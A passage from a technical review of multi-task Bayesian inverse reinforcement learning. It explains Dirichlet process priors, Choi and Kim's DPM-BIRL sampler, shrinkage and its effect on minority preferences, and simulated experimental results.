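For example, suppose the possible rewards split into those that favour the motorway and those that favour the river, and G0 gives each set probability 1/2. The share of commuters who favour the motorway is then 1/2 on average, whatever α is. With α = 1, this share has a 41% chance of being below a tenth or above nine tenths. With α = 2, every share is equally likely, as in the earlier example with rewards X and Y. With α = 100, the share usually lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

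If the rewards of n tasks are known, the posterior is again a Dirichlet process, with concentration α + n. Its base distribution is a mixture in which G0 has weight α/(α + n) and each observed reward has weight 1/(α + n). Ferguson interprets the concentration as the strength of the prior guess, measured as a number of observations.

This update also helps explain why tasks can share a reward. If G0 is continuous, the expected fraction of the population whose reward differs from every reward seen in the first n tasks is α/(α + n). With α = 1, this is 10% after nine tasks and 1% after 99. The fraction tends to zero as n grows, so the whole population must consist of distinct rewards, each held by a positive fraction of it. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, use this argument to prove that draws from a Dirichlet process are discrete.

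Ferguson had already proved the same result and considered it partly a disadvantage, because a sample from a discrete distribution eventually contains exact repeats. Someone testing whether measurements come from a smooth distribution would not want a prior under which repeats are normal, but an analyst sorting demonstrations is looking for them.

### The Chinese restaurant process

An analyst can assign tasks to groups without ever writing down the population G. Suppose n tasks already have groups, and group k contains n_k of them. Averaging over all populations, the next task

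- joins group k with probability n_k/(n + α);
- starts a new group, with a reward drawn from G0, with probability α/(n + α).

This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process, after an imagined restaurant with unlimited tables where new customers tend to sit at busy ones. Blackwell and MacQueen describe it using an urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The usual version has finitely many colours, and Blackwell and MacQueen extend it to a continuum.

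The order of the tasks makes no difference. With α = 1, suppose tasks 1 and 2 share a group and task 3 is alone. In the order 1, 2, 3, the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the order 1, 3, 2, task 3 starts a new group with probability 1/2 and task 2 then joins task 1 with probability 1/3, which again gives 1/6. For M tasks in K groups, the general formula is

P(grouping) = α^K · Π_k (n_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + M − 1)]

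Larger values of α give more groups. With α = 1, the expected number is 2.9 for ten tasks and 5.2 for a hundred. With α = 5, the expected numbers are 5.8 and 15.7.

The rule is also the limit of a model with a fixed number of groups, K, as K grows. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) puts a Dirichlet prior on the groups' shares, with every parameter equal to α/K. The next task then joins group k with probability (n_k + α/K)/(n + α). Suppose nine tasks are in groups of 6 and 3, and α = 1. With K = 5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.32 for the two occupied groups and 0.06 for the three empty ones together. As K grows, the probabilities for the occupied groups approach 0.6 and 0.3. The probability of joining any particular empty group approaches zero, but the number of empty groups increases, so their combined probability approaches 0.1.

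### Two uses of a Dirichlet prior

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) use a Dirichlet distribution to divide one task's reward among states, while Choi and Kim (2012) use a Dirichlet process to divide the population of tasks among reward functions. The two uses are easy to confuse, especially because Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mention the Dirichlet process when they introduce their prior on a single reward function.

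| | Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) | Choi and Kim (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What the prior divides | The total reward in one task | The population of tasks |
| What receives a share | States | Whole reward functions |
| Effect of small parameters | A few states have most of the reward | A few rewards account for most tasks |

For example, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the 2011 model could mean that one commuter's reward is 0.6 for the clear motorway, 0.3 for the river road and 0.1 for the office. In the 2012 model, the same shares could mean that 60% of commuters have reward X, 30% have reward Y and 10% have a third, which implies, unlike the 2011 shares, that different commuters want the same thing.

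The 2012 use is closer to the hyperprior in the earlier two-reward example, which also described how common each reward was. A Dirichlet process extends this idea from a known list of rewards to an unlimited range. An analyst could combine the two uses by dividing each reward among states with a Dirichlet distribution and using that distribution as G0.

### Choi and Kim's model

Choi and Kim call their model DPM-BIRL, for Dirichlet process mixture and Bayesian IRL. They describe a reward function by D weights, one for each feature of a state or action. In a driving problem, the features might include colliding with another car and driving at high speed, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. In the base distribution, each weight is independently normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, although other priors also work.

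The model generates the demonstrations as follows:

1. The Chinese restaurant process assigns every demonstration m to a group z_m.
2. Each group k gets one reward R_k from G0.
3. The softmax policy for the group's reward produces the actions in each of its demonstrations.

The posterior over groupings and rewards is then

P(z, R_1, …, R_K | D) ∝ P(z | α) · Π_k [ P(R_k) · Π_{m in group k} P(d_m | R_k) ]

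Choi and Kim write the factors in the large brackets as posterior distributions and use an equals sign, which is correct only if those distributions are left unnormalized. If each one summed to 1, averaging over the rewards would leave only P(z | α), and the demonstrations would have no effect on the grouping. Their sampler uses the unnormalized version.

Even ten demonstrations can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and each grouping would require averaging over rewards, so DPM-BIRL uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler instead of enumerating them all. Each sweep reconsiders which group each demonstration belongs to, then adjusts each group's reward. The sampler returns many possible groupings and rewards, which show how uncertain both are, whereas EM gives one best estimate of the rewards.

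### Reassigning a demonstration

To reassign a demonstration d_m, the algorithm sets it aside and counts the n_k other demonstrations in each group k. Given the current rewards, the probability that d_m belongs to group k is proportional to n_k · P(d_m | R_k), where R_k is that group's reward. The probability that d_m belongs in a new group is proportional to α times the average likelihood of d_m over rewards drawn from G0.

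Suppose α = 1 and the other nine demonstrations are in groups of 6 and 3. The demonstration being sorted has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first group's reward, 0.10 under the second's, and 0.01 on average under a new reward.

| Option | Weight from the prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Second group | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
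| New group | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The second group is the most probable, even though it is half the size of the first, because the demonstration is five times as likely under its reward. Longer demonstrations usually produce larger differences in likelihood, so group size matters less for them. The same rule can provide a prior for a demonstration that arrives after the analysis.

The average likelihood for a new group is difficult to compute. Some combinations of prior and likelihood, called conjugate pairs, have a formula for it, but the normal prior and softmax likelihood do not. Averaging over rewards would require solving another decision process for each one.

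Choi and Kim avoid the average. Their sampler proposes a group using only the prior weights, so in the example it would propose the first group with probability 0.6, the second with 0.3 and a new one with 0.1. If it proposes a new group, it draws one reward from G0. It then accepts the move with probability

min{1, P(d_m | proposed reward) / P(d_m | current reward)}

The group sizes do not appear in this formula because the proposal already accounts for them. A proposed move of the demonstration from the first group to the second is always accepted, since 0.10 is larger than 0.02. The reverse move, when proposed, is accepted one time in five.

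To see that this leads to the right probabilities, suppose every new reward has a likelihood of 0.01. In one update, a demonstration in the first group moves to the second with probability 0.30, and one in the second moves to the first with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With the table's probabilities of 0.28 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, moves in the two directions are equally likely, because 0.28 × 0.30 and 0.70 × 0.12 are both about 0.084. The same holds for moves to and from a new group.

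### Adjusting a group's reward

The second step of the sweep changes one group's reward while its members stay the same. Let f(R) be the prior probability of a reward times the likelihood of all the group's demonstrations under it. The sampler proposes

R* = R + (τ²/2) · ∇log f(R) + τ·ε

where the gradient ∇log f(R) points in the direction in which f increases fastest, τ sets the step size, and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. This is a Langevin proposal. It moves towards more probable rewards on average, while the noise lets the sampler explore others.

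Suppose a group of commuters has recorded ten trips, six by motorway and four by river, and the group's current reward is X with c = 1. Under X, the softmax policy predicts 8.58 motorway trips, which is 2.58 too many. The likelihood part of the gradient is therefore negative for the clear motorway (−1.86) and positive for the river road (+2.32). The prior adds a term that pulls each weight towards μ.

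Because proposals favour some directions, the acceptance probability needs a correction:

min{1, f(R*)·g(R*, R) / [f(R)·g(R, R*)]}

Here g(x, y) is the probability density of proposing y from x, a normal density centred on x + (τ²/2)·∇log f(x). Choi and Kim's printed formula for g has x − y where it should have y − x. With small steps, this error would make the sampler converge to a distribution roughly proportional to the cube of the posterior density, as if every demonstration counted three times. Anyone reusing the method can check the formula against Choi and Kim's published Matlab code.

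This step takes less computation than the M step in EM, because EM runs IRL to completion for each group in every round, while DPM-BIRL takes only one step for each group before it updates the grouping again. Katupilla and Lakshminath also alternate between a Chinese restaurant update for the groups and a Metropolis–Hastings update for the reward weights. They calculate values with soft value iteration, a smoothed version of the usual planning method.

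### Why new groups seldom start

When the sampler proposes a new group, it draws the group's reward from G0 without using the demonstration. Neal explains that the rewards compatible with an observation often occupy a much smaller region than the prior covers, especially when the observation has many dimensions, so a few draws may not include a suitable reward.

More reward weights make this worse. Suppose a reward fits a demonstration only if each weight falls within a range that has prior probability 1/3. Then one draw in 9 fits with two weights, one in 729 with six, and about one in 43 million with 16. Choi and Kim used six weights in one experiment and 16 in another. The sampler also proposes a new group in only a tenth of its updates when there are ten demonstrations and α = 1.

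In practice, the chances are usually better than this calculation suggests. A demonstration gives little evidence about features the person never encountered, so the weights on those features can take almost any value. A new reward also only has to explain the demonstration about as well as the current group's reward does, and gradient steps can improve it afterwards. New groups therefore start easily when a demonstration fits its current group very badly. Starting one is harder when the demonstration fits its group tolerably, even if a reward of its own would fit much better.

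The importance sampler for the multitask reward-policy prior has the same problem, but worse, because each sample has to suit all the tasks at once. DPM-BIRL needs a suitable reward for only one demonstration at a time, and its sampler is still correct if it runs long enough. Until then, an analyst may see too few groups only because the sampler has not yet found the rest.

### Other ways to sample the groups

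DPM-BIRL's reassignment step is the simplest form of Algorithm 5 in Neal's paper. Neal also describes two newer methods that consider new groups more often.

Algorithm 7 proposes a new group for every demonstration that shares its group with others. To compensate for making this proposal so often, it multiplies the likelihood ratio by α/(M − 1), where M is the number of demonstrations. A second pass then moves demonstrations among the existing groups, using their exact probabilities.

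Algorithm 8 temporarily adds several candidate groups, each with a reward drawn from G0, and divides the weight α evenly among them. With two candidates in the earlier example, each would have a weight of 0.5. The algorithm then picks one of the existing or candidate groups with probability proportional to its weight times its likelihood. A few draws estimate the average likelihood only roughly, but Neal shows that the algorithm's long-run distribution is exactly right for any number of candidates. This works because a demonstration that is alone in its group keeps its current reward as one of the candidates. An earlier approach that drew all the candidates afresh could discard a good new reward as soon as it found one.

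Neal compared the methods on nine one-dimensional data points, with α = 1. The autocorrelation time in the table is roughly the number of successive samples equivalent to one independent sample, so lower is better. The last column is a calculation of how many new decision processes each method would have to solve per sweep if the nine data points were demonstrations.

| Method | Time per sweep (microseconds) | Autocorrelation time for the number of groups | New rewards to solve per sweep |
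|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 5, four tries per data point | 8.6 | 8.1 | 4 on average |
| Algorithm 7 | 8.0 | 6.9 | up to 9 |
| Algorithm 8, one candidate | 7.9 | 5.2 | up to 9 |
| Algorithm 8, two candidates | 8.8 | 3.7 | up to 18 |

In Neal's test, Algorithm 8 with two candidates produced more than twice as many effectively independent samples as Algorithm 5 in almost the same time. That advantage may not carry over to IRL, because evaluating a new candidate took almost no computation in Neal's test but requires solving a decision process in IRL. Existing groups take less computation to evaluate because the sampler can store their action values until their rewards change. DPM-BIRL makes only one try per demonstration, so with nine demonstrations it solves the decision process for one new reward per sweep on average.

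Extra candidates also do little to offset the difficulty of having many weights. If one draw in 729 is suitable, two candidates improve the chance to about one in 365. Another approach is to move several demonstrations at once. In *A Split-Merge Markov Chain Monte Carlo Procedure*, Jain and Neal (2004) propose splitting a group or merging two, using a short run of restricted Gibbs sampling to find a sensible split. They report better results than ordinary Gibbs sampling when groups are similar. In 2005, they described a version for non-conjugate models, the class that includes DPM-BIRL.

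### What the model assumes

DPM-BIRL requires the environment's transition probabilities because it calculates Q* for every candidate reward. Choi and Kim had only a simulator for *Mario Bros.*, so they used relative entropy IRL, which does not require a complete model of the environment.

Each demonstration must also have a single, fixed reward. A driver who hurries until the traffic clears and then slows down to enjoy the view has to belong to one group for the whole trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) points out that the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues makes the same assumption, and proposes a model in which the reward can change within a demonstration.

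The analyst must also set α, μ and σ. Neal notes that α can have its own prior, and that updating it requires only the current number of groups.

Choi and Kim use one fixed inverse temperature c, which they call the confidence parameter, for everyone, whereas the multitask reward-policy prior learns how reliability varies between tasks. With a fixed c, people with the same goal but different reliability can end up in separate groups. Suppose two commuters both have reward X, but one has c = 1 and takes the motorway on 86 of 100 trips, while the other has c = 3 and takes it on 99. If the model fixes c at 1, it can explain the second commuter's consistency only with a larger difference in reward between the roads. The records are then about 1,300 times as likely under two separate rewards as under the best shared reward.

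## What does one task tell the learner about another, and when does it mislead?

With a continuous population prior, the learner uses the other tasks to infer which rewards are typical and moves its estimate for each task towards those rewards. With a Dirichlet process, tasks in the same group share one reward, so the learner pools their evidence about it, and tasks in other groups have much less influence. Both kinds of sharing reduce the average error when tasks are alike, but they can assign someone with unusual preferences a reward that fits other people instead.

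### The pull towards the population mean

The simplest case describes each task by one number θ, such as how much more a commuter values the clear motorway than the river road. Suppose θ has a normal distribution across commuters, with mean μ and variance v (the between-task variance). A commuter's own record gives an estimate y, which is θ plus normal noise with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of θ is proportional to

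exp( −(θ − μ)²/(2v) − (y − θ)²/(2s²) )

This is another normal density, and its mean is the value of θ that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (y − θ)/s² = (θ − μ)/v, so

posterior mean = w·y + (1 − w)·μ, where w = v/(v + s²)

Statisticians call this pull "shrinkage." Suppose a commuter's own estimate is 5, the population mean is 1 and the between-task variance is 1. With a noise variance of 4, the weight w on the commuter's own estimate is 0.2 and the posterior mean is 1.8. With a noise variance of 0.25, w is 0.8 and the posterior mean is 4.2. If one day's record has a noise variance of 4, reducing the variance to 0.25 takes 16 days of records.

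The other tasks matter because the analyst has to learn μ and v from them. If there are ten equally noisy records, v is known and the prior on μ is flat, the estimate of μ is the average of the ten commuters' own estimates. With a noise variance of 4, raising one commuter's own estimate by 1 raises everyone else's posterior mean by 0.08. If v is unknown, similar records are evidence that it is small, which strengthens the pull toward μ.

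This formula is only an approximation in IRL because the softmax likelihood is not normal. With several reward weights, w becomes a matrix. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) points out that ordinary regression with a penalty for distance from the population mean gives the same estimate. An analyst who uses such a penalty therefore makes the same assumption about how people resemble each other, even without using Bayesian methods.

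People with long records can strongly affect the mean. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits each user's reward into a population part and a personal deviation. It fits both parts to all the recorded choices together, so users contribute in proportion to their data. If one commuter has recorded 1,000 trips and everyone else one, a plain average over trips gives that commuter 1,000 times the weight of any other. The normal model weights each commuter by 1/(v + s²) when it estimates μ. With v = 1 and a noise variance of 4 per trip, the frequent commuter gets only about five times the weight of any other.

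### One reward for a whole group

Suppose the base distribution G0 of a Dirichlet process is also normal with mean 1 and variance 1. A commuter alone in a group, with an estimate of 5 and a noise variance of 4, has a posterior mean of 1.8, as before. If three others with equally noisy estimates join the group and the four estimates average 5, that average has a noise variance of 1, and all four commuters have a posterior mean of 3.0.

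Commuters in other groups do not affect this number. Choi and Kim fix the mean and standard deviation of G0 beforehand, so their model does not learn from one group what a typical reward looks like in another. The other groups matter only through the prior on groupings, which helps determine which group each commuter belongs to.

Mistakes in grouping can therefore be serious. In one of Choi and Kim's experiments, on *Mario Bros.* players with different styles, the algorithm put one of a coin collector's three demonstrations in the expert player's group. The learned reward for killing an enemy was 1.00 in the expert's group and −0.81 in the coin collector's, so the sign of that reward was wrong for the misplaced demonstration. Averaging over many sampled groupings reduces such errors when a demonstration's group varies between samples.

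### A reward for a new demonstration

Suppose an analyst has sorted M demonstrations into groups, where group k has n_k demonstrations and reward R_k, and wants to infer the reward R behind a new demonstration without repeating the analysis. Under the Chinese restaurant process, R equals R_k with prior probability n_k/(α + M) and is otherwise a fresh draw from G0.

Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility by how well it explains the new demonstration d. The factor 1/(α + M) cancels, and the average reward in the posterior is

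E[R | d] = (1/Z) · [ α · L0 · R0 + Σ_k n_k · P(d | R_k) · R_k ]

Here L0 is the average likelihood of d over rewards drawn from G0, R0 is the posterior mean reward based on d and G0 alone, and Z is the sum of the weights, α · L0 + Σ_k n_k · P(d | R_k). Because the grouping is uncertain, Choi and Kim also average the weighted sum over all the groupings and rewards their sampler returned.

These are the same weights used to reassign a demonstration. In the earlier example, with groups of 6 and 3, they gave a new reward a probability of 0.02. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average only the known rewards, so their method cannot detect a newcomer who wants something else.

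Choi and Kim again avoid computing L0, by replacing G0 with the single reward R̂ that maximizes P(d | R) · G0(R). The weight of a fresh reward becomes α · P(d | R̂) instead of α · L0. This is usually much too large, because R̂ was chosen to fit d. If R̂ has a likelihood of 0.30 in the example, the probability of a fresh reward rises from 0.02 to 0.42.

The error grows with the number of reward weights. In the earlier example with six weights, only one draw from G0 in 729 fits, so the average likelihood is about 1/729 of the best one. The approximation therefore has the same effect as raising α from 1 to 729. The method too often treats a newcomer as a new kind of person, which protects unusual people but wastes information about ordinary ones. A Laplace approximation, which estimates L0 from the height and width of the peak around R̂, would reduce the error without computing the full average.

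The posterior mean can also be a reward that nobody has, such as one halfway between X and Y. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it is still the right reward for choosing one policy under uncertainty, but it can describe the person poorly.

### Tasks that are not interchangeable

These population models treat tasks as exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. *A survey of non-exchangeable priors for Bayesian nonparametric models* (Foti and Williamson, 2012) explains the connection through de Finetti's theorem, by which any infinitely exchangeable sequence can be described as independent draws from one unknown distribution. An analyst can therefore use a population model when there is no reason to distinguish between tasks, but would be discarding information if they knew of a relevant order or subgroup.

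Suppose a learner knows a commuter's reward for each day of two weeks, and it was X on all ten weekdays and Y on all four weekend days. If every split between X and Y was equally likely beforehand, pooling all 14 days gives a probability of 11/16, or 0.69, that the next day has reward X, whether it is a Monday or a Saturday. Analysing the two kinds of day separately gives a probability of 0.92 for a weekday and 0.17 for a weekend day. But the weekend estimate then rests on only four days, and the ten weekdays no longer help even if the two kinds of day have something in common.

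A hierarchical Dirichlet process is a compromise for known subgroups. It draws a central population G_c from a Dirichlet process, then draws a population G_j for each subgroup from another Dirichlet process with G_c as its base distribution:

G_c ~ DP(γ_c, H),  G_j ~ DP(γ, G_c)

H supplies the possible rewards, and γ_c and γ are concentration parameters. Because G_c is discrete, the subgroups can have exactly the same rewards in different proportions, so a preference that is rare overall can be common in one subgroup. For example, suppose γ is 1 and 5% of the central population has reward Y. If four of the ten commuters observed in one town have Y, the next commuter there has Y with probability (4 + 0.05)/11, or 0.37. In a town with no records, the probability is 0.05. Foti and Williamson describe inference for this model as relatively painless, but someone has to supply the right subgroups.

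Some rewards may exist in only one subgroup. *Dependent Dirichlet processes via thinning* (2025) describes a model for this case, the Griffiths–Milne dependent Dirichlet process, which combines a shared component with a separate component for each subgroup.

For a continuous covariate, such as departure time, a dependent Dirichlet process lets the population change gradually with the covariate. The simplest version keeps the group shares fixed and lets the rewards vary, and Foti and Williamson consider it fairly easy to fit. Letting the shares vary suits the commuter better, since hurry becomes more or less common during the day, but Foti and Williamson call inference for the original version of that model "computationally daunting". *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) adds that statisticians have studied these processes much less for clustering than for estimating distributions,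 and that a formula for the probability of a grouping may not exist. An easier option is to let only the base distribution depend on the covariate, through a regression, but *The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models* (2020) warns that this limits the kinds of dependence the model can represent.

### How large groups absorb minority preferences

If one group has 99 demonstrations and α is 1, the next demonstration belongs to it with prior probability 0.99. For a new group to be equally probable once the demonstration is observed, the average likelihood L0 must be 99 times the likelihood under the existing group's reward. With six weights as above, the best-fitting new reward must then explain the demonstration about 72,000 times as well as the group's reward does. If the demonstration joins the group, the group grows to 100, and the factor of 99 rises to 100 for the next unusual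 person.

Even when the minority's reward is known, the learner can treat minority members with short records as if they had the majority's reward. Suppose 990 of 1,000 commuters have reward X, ten have reward Y, and the model has learned these proportions. Each commuter has recorded one trip, with c = 1. Even a commuter who took the river road has reward Y with probability only 0.05, so an assistant using the population model recommends the motorway to everyone, which is right for the 990 commuters with reward X but wrong for all ten with reward Y.

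If the assistant instead gave X and Y equal prior probability and looked at each commuter alone, it would recommend whichever road the commuter had taken. It would be right for about 850 of the majority and eight of the minority. Sharing therefore prevents about 140 mistakes in the majority but causes about eight in the minority. The probabilities are still correct, since most of the people who took the river road once have reward X. Longer records reduce the harm. With five trips each, the population model would identify about seven of the ten commuters in the minority.

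A single average score would hide this, so minority and majority results need to be reported separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a paper on training language models on diverse preferences, reports both for minorities of several sizes.

Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, call the advantage of large groups the "rich-get-richer" property and compare priors that treat group size differently. The table shows how many times as likely the next demonstration must be under a new reward as under the reward of the group of 99 for the two assignments to be equally probable.

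| Prior | Required ratio | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 99 | Strong pull from large groups |
| Dirichlet process, α = 10 | 9.9 | About 24 groups expected among 100 tasks, up from 5 |
| Dirichlet process, α equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 | About 860 | The data can strengthen the pull |
| Pitman–Yor process, α = 1, discount 0.5 | 66 | Group size still matters almost as much |
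| Uniform process, α = 1 | 1 | The order of the tasks affects the result |

Giving α its own prior, the usual way to avoid choosing it by hand, makes matters worse here. A single group of 99 is about 60 times as probable with α = 0.1 as with α = 1, so the model infers that new groups are rare. If most minority members have already been absorbed, the model cannot learn from the grouping that there was a minority.

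The Pitman–Yor process subtracts a fixed discount from the size of each group and adds it to the weight of a new one. *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* (2021) objects that a group's weight still rises in proportion to its size, and proposes a process that lets the analyst control this dependence.

The uniform process gives every existing group the same weight, so the probability of a grouping depends on the order of the tasks. With α = 1, it puts tasks 1 and 2 together and task 3 alone with probability 1/4, but tasks 1 and 3 together and task 2 alone with probability 1/6. It also produces many more groups on average, about 141 among 10,000 tasks compared with 10 for the Dirichlet process. Wallach and colleagues found that the order made little difference in their data, and that the uniform process predicted unseen patent documents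 better than the Dirichlet process. These results might not hold for preferences, especially if most people want the same thing.

### Exceptional people under a continuous prior

A normal population prior has no groups, but it too can erase unusual preferences. It moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean, so the most unusual person's estimate moves furthest. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2025) studies this problem with a well-known dataset of 18 baseball players. The task is to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 turns at bat.

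With a normal prior, a player's own record gets a weight of about a fifth, and the total squared error is less than a third of what it would be without sharing. But Roberto Clemente, who had the best record at that point, was batting .400 and gets a prediction of .290. He went on to bat .346. Increasing the between-task variance would improve his prediction, but it would also pull every ordinary player's prediction less strongly toward the mean.

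Pericchi and Pérez instead replace the normal prior with one that has heavier tails, such as a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values more probable. This prior pulls estimates near the mean at least as strongly as the normal prior does, but its pull fades for estimates far from the mean.

| Player | First 45 at bats | Prediction, normal prior | Prediction, Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
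|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .238 | .316 |

The Cauchy prior reduces the total squared error by another 5%, but it makes the predictions for Johnstone and Munson worse. Their early records were unusual partly by chance, and a heavy-tailed prior gives more weight to unusual records whatever the cause. In the same way, a learner using such a prior would overestimate a commuter's preference for the river road if the commuter happened to take it several times in a row.

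Pericchi and Pérez also prove that using the Cauchy prior is equivalent to keeping a normal prior and penalizing errors more heavily for people far from the mean, so choosing a prior partly means deciding for which people errors matter most.

### When the tasks have little in common

Sharing can also make predictions worse on average. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested this with a language model playing students who choose between differently styled tutor answers. A score of 0 means a method does no better than showing random pairs of answers, and 100 is an unattainable ideal. Among students built from eight distinct profiles, two methods that learn a population mean scored 23, while one that learned about each student separately scored 30. Among students who combined a common set of traits, the same two methods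 scored 34 to 38, and the separate method scored 27 or 28.

The likely reason is that the eight profiles differ too much for one mean to suit them. In the shrinkage formula, underestimating v gives too little weight to each person's own choices. Puech and colleagues propose a method that learns how widely users vary as well as their average. It scored 48 on the eight profiles, and removing the information about spread made it worse on every set of students.

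In a separate simulation where users had no shared structure, every comparison method that shared information did worse than learning about each user separately, increasing the avoidable loss by 48% to 207%. One of the two safeguards Puech and colleagues use is to reserve part of the prior for people unlike anyone seen so far. After n users, they reserve at least α/(α + n), which is the Dirichlet process's probability of a new group. With their setting of α = 20, this minimum is 20% after 80 users and 5% after 350.

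Second, an "evidence gate" lets the population prior guide choices only while it predicts past users' choices better than the separate learner does. On the unrelated users, the method did about as well as learning separately, but without the gate its avoidable loss was 13% higher. The gate does little harm when sharing is useful, although it delays sharing until at least eight users have finished. It would not protect the ten commuters with reward Y, because it compares prediction accuracy averaged over users, and the population prior predicts the other 990 so well.

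## How much has sharing across tasks been shown to help?

In simulations, sharing information across tasks has usually brought the learner closer to what each person wants, if the learner groups the tasks correctly. The clearest figures come from a simulated highway, where Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process mixture, DPM-BIRL, lost about a third less value than fitting each demonstration separately. On the same problem, a version of expectation-maximization (EM) that often merged different drivers lost almost nine times as much value as separate fitting.

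Most of these experiments report the expected value difference (EVD):

EVD = V*_R − V^π_R

Here R is the person's true reward, V*_R is the most value anyone could expect under it, and π is the best policy for the reward that the learner inferred. A lower EVD is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a commuter has reward X but the learner infers Y. The learner then takes the river road, which is worth 1.8 to this commuter, instead of the motorway, which is worth 3.6, so the EVD is 1.8. If the learner infers rewards of 50 and 20 where the true ones are 5 and 2, it still takes the motorway and the EVD is 0. EVD measures how well the inferred reward guides decisions, regardless of how closely its numbers match the true ones. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, which is one reason most of the tests use simulated people.

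### The 2011 experiments

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first compared samplers on the chain, a standard test problem in which an agent can move along a row of states towards a large reward at the far end or return to the start for a small one. They used five states and a discount factor of 0.95, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Metropolis–Hastings with a single chain of samples did slightly better than the simple weighting scheme in Algorithm 1. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that explored at random 1% of the time, so its behaviour did not follow the softmax policy the model assumes.

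To test sharing, they used a generalised version of the chain and drew its rewards from a Dirichlet distribution. They spread a total of ten demonstrations over one, two, five or ten tasks, and compared the multitask reward-policy prior (MRP) with an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. MRP's advantage grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten.

This result is weaker evidence for sharing than it appears, because imitation gets harder as the demonstrations are divided among more tasks. With one task, the imitator has ten demonstrations of the behaviour it has to copy, but with ten tasks it has only one demonstration of each, or a mixture of ten behaviours if it pools them. A method that inferred each task's reward separately might also have outperformed the imitator. The experiment shows that MRP performs better than imitation when each task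 has few demonstrations, but it cannot show how much of that advantage comes from the other tasks.

The second experiment used randomly generated decision problems. Each task had one 50-step demonstration from a softmax demonstrator with an inverse temperature c between 2 and 8. The rewards came from a hierarchical model like the one MRP assumes. The comparison methods included Ng and Russell's linear programming method, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and an earlier sampler by the same researchers, which assumes that all demonstrations share one reward. The score was the value lost relative to the optimal policy, summed over states and averaged over 100 runs.

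With 20 tasks, even the single-reward sampler found policies that beat the demonstrators, and the multitask sampler did clearly better still. When Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fixed c at 8 and added tasks, the multitask sampler's advantage grew while the single-reward sampler slowly got worse. They take this as a sign that the multitask model was estimating the population well. That is plausible, but the gap grew partly because the single-reward sampler got worse.

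A single reward should do worse here the less alike the tasks were, but how alike they were is unclear from the description. The parameters of the Dirichlet distribution came from a Gamma(1, 10), where the 10 could be a scale or a rate. If it is a scale, the parameters average 10, and in a problem with ten states the rewards of two tasks have a correlation of about 0.9. If it is a rate, the parameters average 0.1 and the correlation is below 0.2. The single-reward sampler's slow decline fits a scale better. If the 10 is a scale, the experiment tested sharing among people who wanted nearly the same thing.

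Neither experiment reports a comparison with Bayesian IRL run separately on each task. One compares sharing with copying, and the other mainly with methods that ignore differences between tasks. An analyst with one short record per person usually chooses between a population prior and a prior picked by hand, and these experiments do not measure the difference between those two.

### Combining several imperfect teachers

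Karlsson's thesis, for which Dimitrakakis was the examiner, tests the policy optimality prior (MPO) on five simulated experts in a random problem with 20 states and five actions. In the first test, all the experts had the same reward but differed in reliability. The policy based on the average of the five inferred rewards did no better than the best policy inferred from a single expert, and its loss was roughly the average of the five individual losses.

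In the second test, each expert's reward was a common reward plus random noise, and this time the combined policy beat every individual expert. However, Karlsson judged all the policies by the common reward rather than by each expert's own reward. The test therefore measures whether averaging several teachers can recover what they have in common, not whether one teacher's demonstrations help an assistant serve another.

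The noise also seems to have been very large. If the common reward came from the same distribution as in the first test, its 20 weights averaged 0.05, while the noise added to each had a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the five experts' true rewards would then raise the correlation with the common reward only from about 0.02 to 0.05. With so little signal, the combined policy could easily have done better by chance.

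Karlsson found a similar benefit in tic-tac-toe. He wrote three artificial players that each ignored some features of the board, such as forks or corners. In two runs, the policy based on their averaged rewards scored higher than the policies inferred from individual players. The opponent moved at random unless it could win immediately. The gain here is easier to explain because each player could supply knowledge that the others lacked.

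### When grouping begins to help

Choi and Kim did include separate fitting among their baselines. Their first test used an eight-by-eight grid divided into 16 square regions. An agent could move in four directions, but one move in five failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had a 0.2 probability of having a reward, and the rewards were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, so an agent had rewards in about three regions on average. All the demonstrations came from three reward functions, and each was 40 steps long. The researchers repeated the test on ten random problems.

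With few demonstrations per reward function, DPM-BIRL and EM grouped the demonstrations poorly and did about as well as separate fitting. Both became better than separate fitting as the number increased towards 12. DPM-BIRL had a significantly lower EVD than EM, whether EM was limited to three, six or nine groups. It also inferred the reward behind a new demonstration better than EM did, and with ten demonstrations per reward function it converged in much less computing time.

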